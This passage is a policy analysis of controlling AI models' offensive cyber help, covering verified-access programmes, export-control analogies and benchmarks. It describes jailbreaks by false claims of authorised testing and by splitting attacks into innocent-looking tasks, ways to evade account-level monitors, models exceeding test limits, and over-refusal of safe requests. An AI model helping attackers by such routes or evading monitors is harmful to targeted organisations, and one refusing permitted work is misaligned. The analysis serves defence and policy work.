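A developer has reasons to describe the baseline differently at different times. It wants to show at launch that its model can do things no other model can, but after someone finds a jailbreak, it wants to show that other developers' models can do the same things. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that Fable 5 offered attackers nothing unique. Both statements can be true, but the second is true only while the safeguards hold.

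Researchers have little influence over how developers grade the jailbreaks they report. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* draws on Gleave's experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Gleave found that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't promise to act. An outside body could measure the baseline fairly cheaply by running the same set of flaws through a fixed list of public models and publishing the results. CAISI would be an obvious candidate, although it belongs to the department that issued the June order.

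The testers' effort would still affect the answer. An older model may find a flaw only on the twentieth attempt or after someone points it to the right file. Testers who already know where the flaw is can easily overestimate what an attacker with the same model would find.

The baseline of existing tools also changes quickly. Anthropic dropped its block on searching source code for flaws within three months of launching Fable 5. Export officials, by contrast, have kept the 56-bit limit in place while technology has advanced. A developer can update its rule faster, but its classifier still can't predict from a request how hard the flaw will be to find.

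Two companies can also each justify allowing a capability by pointing to the other's model, so neither has to show that the capability is safe. Small increases can add up too. If a rule permits any new model that finds at most 10% more flaws than the best one available, then after eight such releases the newest model could find more than twice as many flaws as the original without any release having broken the rule.

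If one company releases a capable model with poor safeguards, an uplift test lets all its competitors relax theirs, so the least careful developer sets the standard for the others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* takes this view in its subtitle, which says that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model.

The foreign availability criteria offer a partial remedy, because they count only sources outside the United States. Of the three models that Anthropic named as able to find the flaws in Amazon's report, only Kimi K2.7 would qualify. Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer justify their releases by pointing to each other. But a single easily available foreign model of comparable quality would defeat the control, and American companies can't prevent its release. A regulator could instead fix the baseline at a certain date and revise it on a schedule, as the Wassenaar states do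 with computer speeds. This would stop the drift, though developers would have to withhold some widely available help between revisions.

### The six requests under an uplift test

The table assumes that uplift is the only test, which no developer proposes.

| Request | What people can already get | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: find and fix a memory flaw | Scanners and other models that find many such flaws | Allowed for ordinary flaws. Over-inclusive for those that only the newest model can find |
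| B: proof-of-concept exploit for a published flaw | Often a public exploit, but not always on the day of the patch | Blocked at first, allowed later. Over-inclusive while it is blocked |
| C: hooking library for a security product | Existing libraries such as Detours | Allowed, correctly |
| D: hidden remote administration tool | Cheap commercial spyware | Allowed. Under-inclusive |
| E: encrypt files, delete backups | Ordinary encryption tools and existing ransomware | Allowed. Under-inclusive |
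| F: traffic generator | Free load-testing tools | Allowed. Under-inclusive if the server is a stranger's |

The test does badly on D, E and F because these programs do harm with old techniques. NanoCore cost $25 and needed no new discovery. What a model adds also depends on the user, because a model that writes ordinary ransomware teaches an expert almost nothing but may give a beginner a working program they could not have written. The CJS scale gives most weight to helping experts. That suits a search for the most dangerous jailbreaks, but it underrates help that turns many beginners into competent criminals.

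Request B raises a timing problem. When a vendor publishes a patch, an administrator who wants to check it and an attacker who wants to reach unpatched machines may both lack an exploit. The model's help adds the same amount to what each can do. A few weeks later, a public exploit may exist and the test would allow the request, but by then the administrator has had to install the patch without checking it.

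## Deciding by who is asking: verified access for security work

An administrator checking a patch and an attacker targeting unpatched machines can send a model the same request, so developers have begun to check the person as well as the request. They can relax some of the model's cyber safeguards for users who prove who they are and what work they do. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the need for this with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone repairing software or planning to attack it.

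License Exception ACE also depends largely on the recipient, but exporters decide for themselves whether they meet its conditions. Users of verified access programmes need the developer's approval first.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program in April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7, according to *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), a blog post on red team work. The program began with a single level of access, which unblocked dual-use work but nothing Anthropic classed as prohibited. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant in September, limited the approval to the uses described in the application. Command and control, mass data theft and ransomware stayed blocked.

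In October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers, for Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
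| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target decision time | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer | None |

For Defense Access, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work but don't have to prove any skill.

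Red Team applicants need evidence of professional standing. A testing firm can offer a recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability, or full membership of FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. An in-house team must document its employer's security programme and its own experience, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Specialized applicants must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain what work they can't do with Red Team Access.

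Organisations also attest to security controls that make their accounts harder to steal. Defense Access requires them to use a second login factor and to replace API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it also requires phishing-resistant login and bans long-lived keys. The higher tiers add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic.

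Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse. By default, its staff can also review conversations that automated systems flag. This is a substantial demand, because a security team's prompts may describe flaws it hasn't yet fixed. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep the exemption for internal work.

Anthropic forbids some acts, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks, in every tier of access, whoever asks. Approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that tests clients' systems needs a separate approval, and its clients may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model.

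### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, individuals verified their identity on a web page and companies applied through their OpenAI representative. *Cyber Safety* also says OpenAI wants "very few users" to need the programme. In April, OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer guardrails, for vetted vendors and researchers.

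Its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was trained mainly to be more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), and was not meant to be much more capable. The vetting therefore controlled which requests the model would accept more than its underlying capability.

On 10 August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and patch validation, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and controlled vulnerability research. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that at launch Blue removed the system-level guardrails around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model itself could still refuse some requests.

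By the end of November, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept their standard safeguards unless the user had Red. Members of Red could also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber required a further approval.

OpenAI reviews an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion probably favours well-known organisations. Approved members must still switch Daybreak on for the request, so their ordinary work stays under the standard safeguards. Some blocks remain even with Red, and members may not pass their access on to customers. Security vendors that want to build the models into their products have a separate partner programme.

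### Requests B and D at each tier

OpenAI's May announcement includes an example very close to request B, the proof-of-concept exploit for checking a patch. The user asks for an exploit of a published flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. The standard GPT-5.5 either blocks the request or offers a version scanner and detection rules instead. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to run it against. When the user then asks the model to try the exploit on a live domain, only GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

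The levels in this example depend partly on where the exploit runs, which sensibly separates checking a patch from attacking someone else's system. But the published exchange contains no proof that the user controls the domain, and OpenAI relies instead on having vetted the user.

The table applies the published rules to B and to request D, the remote administration tool that hides from the device's user.

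| Access | B: proof-of-concept exploit | D: hidden remote administration tool |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Uncertain: validation is allowed, but exploit development belongs to Red Team | Outside the tier, though members can analyse a captured tool |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Allowed | Probably allowed for an authorised exercise |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Allowed | Probably allowed, including in authorised tests of critical systems |
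| OpenAI, Blue | Allowed on models with reduced refusals | Probably blocked: in May OpenAI still blocked stealth and persistence for verified users |
| OpenAI, Red | Allowed | Possibly allowed for an authorised assessment |

Request B falls between Anthropic's two lower tiers because a defender may have to write an exploit to validate a flaw. This ambiguity matters a great deal to independent researchers because individuals can't apply for Red Team Access.

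The tiers handle D better. An abusive partner who asks for the tool could not plausibly qualify for either company's higher tier, while a professional red team can get help imitating real spyware. But the resulting program could be almost identical to FinSpy. Its lawful use depends on the device owner's consent, and neither company checks that consent for each target.

### The developer as licensing officer

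An approval resembles an export licence in that the applicant describes a use and someone else decides whether to allow it. But a licensing officer can see little of what a buyer does with a tool after delivery. Anthropic and OpenAI run their models themselves, so they can monitor the work and end access immediately. This lets them approve a whole category of work without reviewing every exploit.

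Anthropic and OpenAI also have more freedom than an official applying a published regulation. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Both companies are judging their own customers, and they have two reasons to favour a large customer over an independent researcher: it brings in more revenue and is easier to verify. OpenAI says, though, that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

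Some of Anthropic's criteria are similar to those used in export control. An October version of its rules lists an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. That caution could matter more than all the credentials, because a firm like Hacking Team could probably have shown a business registration, skilled staff and client references, but its customer list would have counted against it.

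Applicants have limited ways to contest a refusal. In July Anthropic expected to decline some eligible applications by mistake and offered an appeal form. Its October rules instead let refused applicants reapply after seven days. Reapplying helps applicants who have new evidence, but not those who think Anthropic misjudged the evidence they already submitted.

The US government takes part in the most sensitive decisions. Anthropic says it reviews every application for Specialized Access "in collaboration with the US government", but does not specify which agency is involved or whether it has a veto. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without a new approval for their current models.

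The government had already gone further in June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The company expected broader access within weeks. Anthropic's highest tier gives the government a more lasting role but covers far fewer users.

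### Admissions, delays and lost access

Neither company has published figures showing how well its vetting works, such as how many applicants it refuses and how many of those were legitimate. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI planned to expand Trusted Access to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reports that in June Anthropic extended Mythos to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries, but this figure counts Mythos users, not members of the verification programme.

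Evidence on waiting times is also thin. Anthropic's target was two business days in July and seven in early October, before it set separate targets for Defense Access and Red Team Access. These targets don't show how long reviews actually took, but Anthropic acknowledges that Red Team reviews are running late, which shows that demand has exceeded its capacity to review.

The most serious complaints concern access that disappeared after approval. Around 19 August 2026, users of OpenAI's forum reported losing Daybreak Blue without warning. A notice in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, evidently from OpenAI staff, attributed the loss to a "technical issue" affecting "a limited set of users" and asked them to verify again. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that five researchers told TechCrunch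 they had lost access. OpenAI told one of them that "this was an issue on our end".

The evidence therefore points to a fault rather than a deliberate removal of researchers. The losses looked more suspicious than they probably were because OpenAI had paused some model training over security concerns that same week.

Several users wrote that the new check, meant as a repair, rejected them, and one wrote that they could no longer start it after three attempts. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had held approved access for more than a month writes that support staff said they could neither restore the old result nor change the new one. These accounts are unverified and come from an unknown share of those affected. If they are accurate, people OpenAI had already approved lost their access through its error and had no one who could correct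 it.

Independent researchers have fewer options even when the system works. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, though OpenAI has made some exceptions for Red. Blue doesn't reduce refusals on the GPT-6.2 models, so an independent bug hunter with Blue faces the same safeguards on those models as someone with no approval.

This fits poorly with OpenAI's early case for wide access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quoted Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, as saying in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI responds that access will broaden as its verification and monitoring improve. Anthropic points out that everyday secure development needs no approval. It has also offered $35 million in usage credits to help open-source developers fix vulnerabilities, according to ThaiCERT's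 *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

Researchers outside the United States can join both programmes, and in September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government for defending civilian infrastructure. But Anthropic may count a country's laws against an organisation, and researchers can't change the laws of the country they live in. In June, Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality. Its identity checks only partly solve this, because a driving licence, unlike a passport, generally doesn't show nationality, and an approved organisation assigns access to its own staff.

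Security teams that depend on these programmes can lose access to a working tool because of someone else's decision or mistake. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* advises organisations to monitor how often models refuse their work and to plan for "operational sovereignty". For example, a team might keep a model it runs itself for tasks that must not be blocked.

### What a verified identity leaves open

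Stronger logins and short-lived keys protect well against thieves, but much less against a member who lends out their account. An approved tester can type in a friend's request, and the company will see a genuine user on an approved device. Seat limits and monitoring make this riskier but don't prevent it. Defense Access on Anthropic's Team plans is even looser, because it applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

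Vetting can establish that a person exists, works for a real company and has a professional reason to write exploits, but not how they will use those exploits. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as an addition to its other safeguards. A tester might apply honestly and later use the access to attack a former employer's network. OpenAI could detect this if the model carried out the attack, but probably not if the tester copied the exploit and ran it elsewhere.

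Verifying that a user is honest also doesn't limit what an AI agent does. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners in which models went beyond the intended limits of the tests. Some of the partners' evaluations used lowered safeguards. OpenAI knew who its partners were, but preventing these incidents would have required tighter technical limits on the models.

The programmes also don't bind anyone who uses a different model. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access, it expected many capable cyber models to become widely available soon, including open-weight models, which people can download and run without an account. If OpenAI was right, vetting can only delay attackers' access to the newest abilities. The delay is still useful if defenders use it to find and fix flaws first. This is a strong reason to admit legitimate defenders quickly, because a red team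 that waits weeks for approval loses part of the head start the programme was meant to give it.

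## Evading a rule by describing the same thing differently

Even after a developer has checked who a user is, it still has to rely on a description of the work, and that description usually comes from the person who wants approval. Redescription means presenting the same software or request in another way so that a rule no longer applies. It takes four forms:

- **A new name.** Gamma called FinSpy a "remote monitoring solution".
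- **A new stated purpose.** Someone who wants to break into a company says the company hired them to test its security.
- **A new legal category.** An exporter moves a product to a more lenient control entry, or arranges the paperwork so that the sale seems to be another firm's business.
- **Division into parts.** Someone asks for the pieces of an attack one at a time, so that each looks innocent.

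Some redescription is honest. A company that reclassifies a product under the correct entry has followed the law, even if it no longer needs a licence.

### Legal routes out of the intrusion software entries

The 2021 US rule gives exporters three ways to take an item out of the intrusion software entries without changing what the item can do. BIS deliberately allowed all three, though one has a side effect it may not have wanted.

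The broadest exemption is for "published" software and technology, meaning anything that anyone can get and freely pass on. BIS confirmed that the export rules don't apply to it. A licence can't stop foreigners from getting what they can already download, and requiring one before publication would burden open research and open-source software.

A tool for delivering exploits can need a licence when its maker sells it to ten customers but not when the maker posts it for everyone, including attackers. This would be a serious loophole if capability were the only concern. But publishing is a poor way for a spyware company to avoid the licence requirement, because it would be giving its product away and letting antivirus firms study it. Any private updates or unpublished know-how it then supplied to a customer could still need a licence. The maker also has to change how the software circulates,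 which is harder than changing what it is called.

Encryption offers another way around the intrusion software entries. An intrusion tool that also has certain encryption functions belongs under the encryption entries, so their licence exceptions and licensing policies apply to it. BIS wanted products already in those entries to stay there, and exporters needed to know which entry applies when a product fits two.

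BIS limited License Exception ACE to items that are not also encryption items. As a side effect, ACE's bar on unauthorised use doesn't apply to products classified under the encryption entries. Spyware makers already have good reason to encrypt the traffic between an implant and its server, so some of their products may qualify as encryption items even if the makers aren't trying to avoid the rule.

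Several limits make this less useful to them. The encryption must remain present and usable in the finished product. Source code and technology for the intrusion functions are not reclassified with it. If the product also falls under the controls on surreptitious listening, which cover devices and software for secretly intercepting communications, those controls prevail and apply worldwide. The encryption entries also restrict exports, and Britain used them against Gamma before any entry on intrusion software existed.

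The exclusion for vulnerability disclosure depends most on what the exporter says, since a broker who buys exploits for resale could describe the purchases as disclosure. But an official can check whether the recipient is responsible for fixing the flaw, as the exclusion requires. BIS also added a note allowing it to request information about anything exporters treat as excluded. BIS said the note required no extra compliance measures, so an official who asks may find few records.

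A genuine disclosure can come from an attacker. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted.

### FinFisher's sale to Turkey

In May 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former executives of FinFisher, the Munich-based group behind FinSpy, with illegally selling surveillance software to Turkey's secret services, according to DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023). The company allegedly disguised the seller without changing the software's description.

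Prosecutors said the executives decided to run such exports on paper through a company in Bulgaria, without a licence, according to a statement quoted in WorldECR (2023). This made it look as if the Munich operation no longer served customers outside the EU, although it still managed all the business. The Turkish contract, signed at the end of January 2015, was worth €5.04 million and covered software, hardware, technical support and training. It named the Bulgarian company as the seller, and neither Germany nor Bulgaria issued a licence, according to The Local. In 2017 a fake website offered FinSpy as a download to members of a Turkish opposition movement.

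These are prosecutors' allegations, which no court has confirmed. If they are right, the functional definition worked, because the executives hid the sale instead of arguing that FinSpy wasn't covered. Naming a Bulgarian seller didn't remove the duty to get a licence, since Bulgaria is in the EU and applies the same control list, but it made the sale harder for German officials to notice. Evidence of who ran the business would have helped those officials, but a better description of the software would not have.

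That evidence took years to have any effect. Four civil society organisations filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and the group ceased operations in spring 2022, before the charges came, according to ECCHR's *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations*. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil rights organisation, says complicated international company structures have generally made such exports hard to prosecute.

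### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

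The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Their software then split each attack into small technical tasks, which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

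Anthropic's policy at the time already prohibited attacking systems without permission, but the rule was misapplied because the hackers lied about having permission. They also relied overwhelmingly on open-source testing tools, so a rule against writing malware would have applied to little of their work. They were eventually detected because the activity was sustained. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

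The report is Anthropic's own account of an attack on its service, and outsiders can't check the 80 to 90% figure. But the company had no obvious reason to invent the most damaging detail, that a false claim of authorised testing worked. It also reported that Claude sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work, which slowed the hackers down.

By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It found no cyber misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. That is encouraging, but Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

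A request to a model can also change category. The June 2026 export order arose from a request to repair code that led Fable 5 to demonstrate an exploit.

### How much a stated purpose changes a refusal

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) measured how models respond when a user gives an innocent reason for a request. They gave five models 50 tasks based on known software flaws, each with three stages: explaining the flaw, writing a proof of concept and writing a full exploit. They counted the explanations and the less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky. They then repeated the requests with four different openings, in which the user claimed to be doing university coursework, defending their own company's software, testing a client's system with written permission, or running a benchmark.

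Three models barely changed. GPT-5.6 Terra became easier to misuse, as its refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the opening explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it became less useful to defenders, as the share of safe requests it helped with fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. The researchers ran each test only once, so the smaller differences may be chance.

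A model can also resist false claims of purpose by ignoring purpose. In the full benchmark of 430 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request for a proof of concept or exploit, including 157 proofs of concept that the researchers considered safe. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused only five of its 1,290 requests of any kind. An explanation could therefore make little difference with either model. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models, 99.5% of refusals came from the companies' filters, so these results reflect the filters much more than the models' own judgement.

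Research outside security supports the same conclusion. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested 13 requests rewritten so that the stated goal was to improve a document rather than mislead its readers. Refusals across eight models fell only from 44.2% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate set of 32 requests, openly stating which facts the user wanted to conceal raised refusals from 49% to 65%. These models' refusals seem to have depended more on what the output would do than on what the user wanted it for.

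Claiming authority can make a model more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that three of four small models refused more often when the user claimed to be a lawyer or to act for a supreme court. The fourth refused almost nothing, with or without such a claim. Campbell and colleagues similarly found that students in a defence competition met more refusals when they mentioned their role.

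### Why capability rules and purpose rules fail differently

A capability rule should apply even when a program is given a new name or purpose. A program that secretly copies a phone's messages does so whatever its seller calls it, and someone who examines the code can discover this. A classifier may still react to the name, as models did when Linder and colleagues changed only a request's opening lines, but that is a fault in how the rule is applied.

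Splitting a program into parts is a problem for the rule itself, because often only the whole program has the capability. For example, a component that meets only one of the two clauses in the 2013 definition isn't intrusion software. Linder and colleagues, who argue for judging technical content over stated intent, accept this limit. They regard the 2025 campaign as a case in which individually minor requests added up to an attack, and call their own framework "necessary but not sufficient".

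A purpose rule has the opposite weakness. Once a court knows someone wanted to spy on a former partner, it can treat even a small piece of the software as preparation for the crime. But if the only evidence of purpose is what the user says, the user can evade the rule by lying.

Combining the two tests helps only if the drafter chooses correctly between "and" and "or". If a rule forbids help only when the capability is dangerous *and* the purpose is bad, an evader has to defeat just one test, by dividing the task or by lying about the purpose. If the rule forbids help when *either* condition holds, an evader has to do both, but the rule also blocks every defender who needs a dangerous capability. The words "specially designed" make the Wassenaar definition a rule of the first kind. Anthropic's July categories for Fable 5 were closer to the second, since they blocked exploit development regardless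 of who asked.

The hackers of 2025 did both, so even the stricter kind of rule would have missed some of their tasks. It would still have caught others, because some tasks, such as writing an exploit or trying out stolen passwords, stay dangerous however finely someone divides the work. Anthropic later blocked both of these tasks for Fable 5 as high-risk.

The US test for "specially designed" covers components as well as finished products, so a company can't avoid the licence requirement merely by shipping a product in pieces.

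### Requests A, D and F

Request A is to find and fix a memory flaw. A purpose rule has to rely on the user's unproven claim to own the code, and a capability rule can't distinguish an owner from an attacker. Finding the flaw is also a natural first step for an attacker who splits an attack across several requests. The developer is more likely to notice an attacker later, if the same user asks for an exploit or names a target, so it makes more sense to allow A and monitor what the user asks next.

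Request D is for a remote administration tool that hides from the device's user. A capability rule handles renaming well in this case, because the program still hides even if the requester calls it support software. The rule is easier to evade if the requester splits the work into two requests, one for an ordinary support tool and a later one for a change to its notifications. Each request is routine, and only someone who sees both would recognise that together they produce a hidden tool.

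A user making Request F, for the traffic generator, doesn't need to disguise the task or divide it, because "load testing" accurately describes the program even when the server belongs to a stranger. A capability rule has to treat the engineer and the attacker alike, and a purpose rule fails if the user lies about whose server it is.

### Judging answers, sessions and accounts

When users try to evade a rule by describing the same thing differently, developers can respond by looking at more than the request. Looking at more context makes some evasions harder, but it also exposes more of what innocent users do.

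**Answers.** Checking the answer catches many requests that use a false name or purpose, because the check applies to what the model has written. It reduces privacy only a little, since the developer's system has to process the answer anyway. But the check can come too late when a model works as an agent. Saebo and colleagues found 12 cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra ended with a refusal after leaving a working proof of concept or exploit in the workspace.

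False alarms also remain, partly because experts disagree about what is dangerous. Saebo and colleagues had three security researchers rate how far each proof of concept would take someone towards a working attack. In about one in six comparisons, one expert's rating counted as safe and another's as risky.

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can recognise an attack that the user has split across its messages. Giving the model its own earlier work is not enough. When Saebo and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Terra carry its work from one stage to the next, it refused 41 requests, compared with 44 when it started fresh each time, and completed slightly more of the risky tasks. The test was small, but it suggests that a separate system has to check the whole sequence. The drawback is that long, legitimate security jobs give such a system more chances to raise a false alarm.

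A developer can also look for patterns across everything an account does. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse, which it found through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Its usage policy also forbids coordinating malicious activity across several accounts, so splitting an attack among them breaks the rules even if every request looks harmless.

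Account monitoring reduces users' privacy, because the developer has to keep and search their past work. It can also identify the wrong person. An extortionist described in Anthropic's September report stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks make it harder to open many accounts, but they don't prevent that kind of theft.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks divided among accounts. A weaker model planned the work and gave pieces of it to a stronger model without revealing the aim. The weaker model solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises alone, but solved 37 to 40% of them this way. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly all the attacks divided within a conversation, but only about 20% of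 those divided among accounts.

Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that groups similar requests from different users and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. They hid the attacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. At the same false-alarm rate, the ordinary monitor caught 55%. The new monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of the traffic.

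That is a real improvement, but a developer with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them. The harmless traffic in the experiment was also mostly ordinary programming and web tasks. Penetration testers would look much more like the attackers, especially when several colleagues work on the same client's network from separate accounts.

Changing the words used in requests can also delay a review by the monitor. Six people who fully understood how the monitor worked spent two months attacking it, and found that a change of vocabulary could scatter related requests among different groups. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several groups, but they say a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence.

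This monitoring also intrudes on privacy more than the other methods do, because it compares each user's work with that of strangers and may show extracts from both to a reviewing model. It still covers only one company's customers, so an attacker who divided the work among several developers' models would escape it unless those companies compared conversations across their services.
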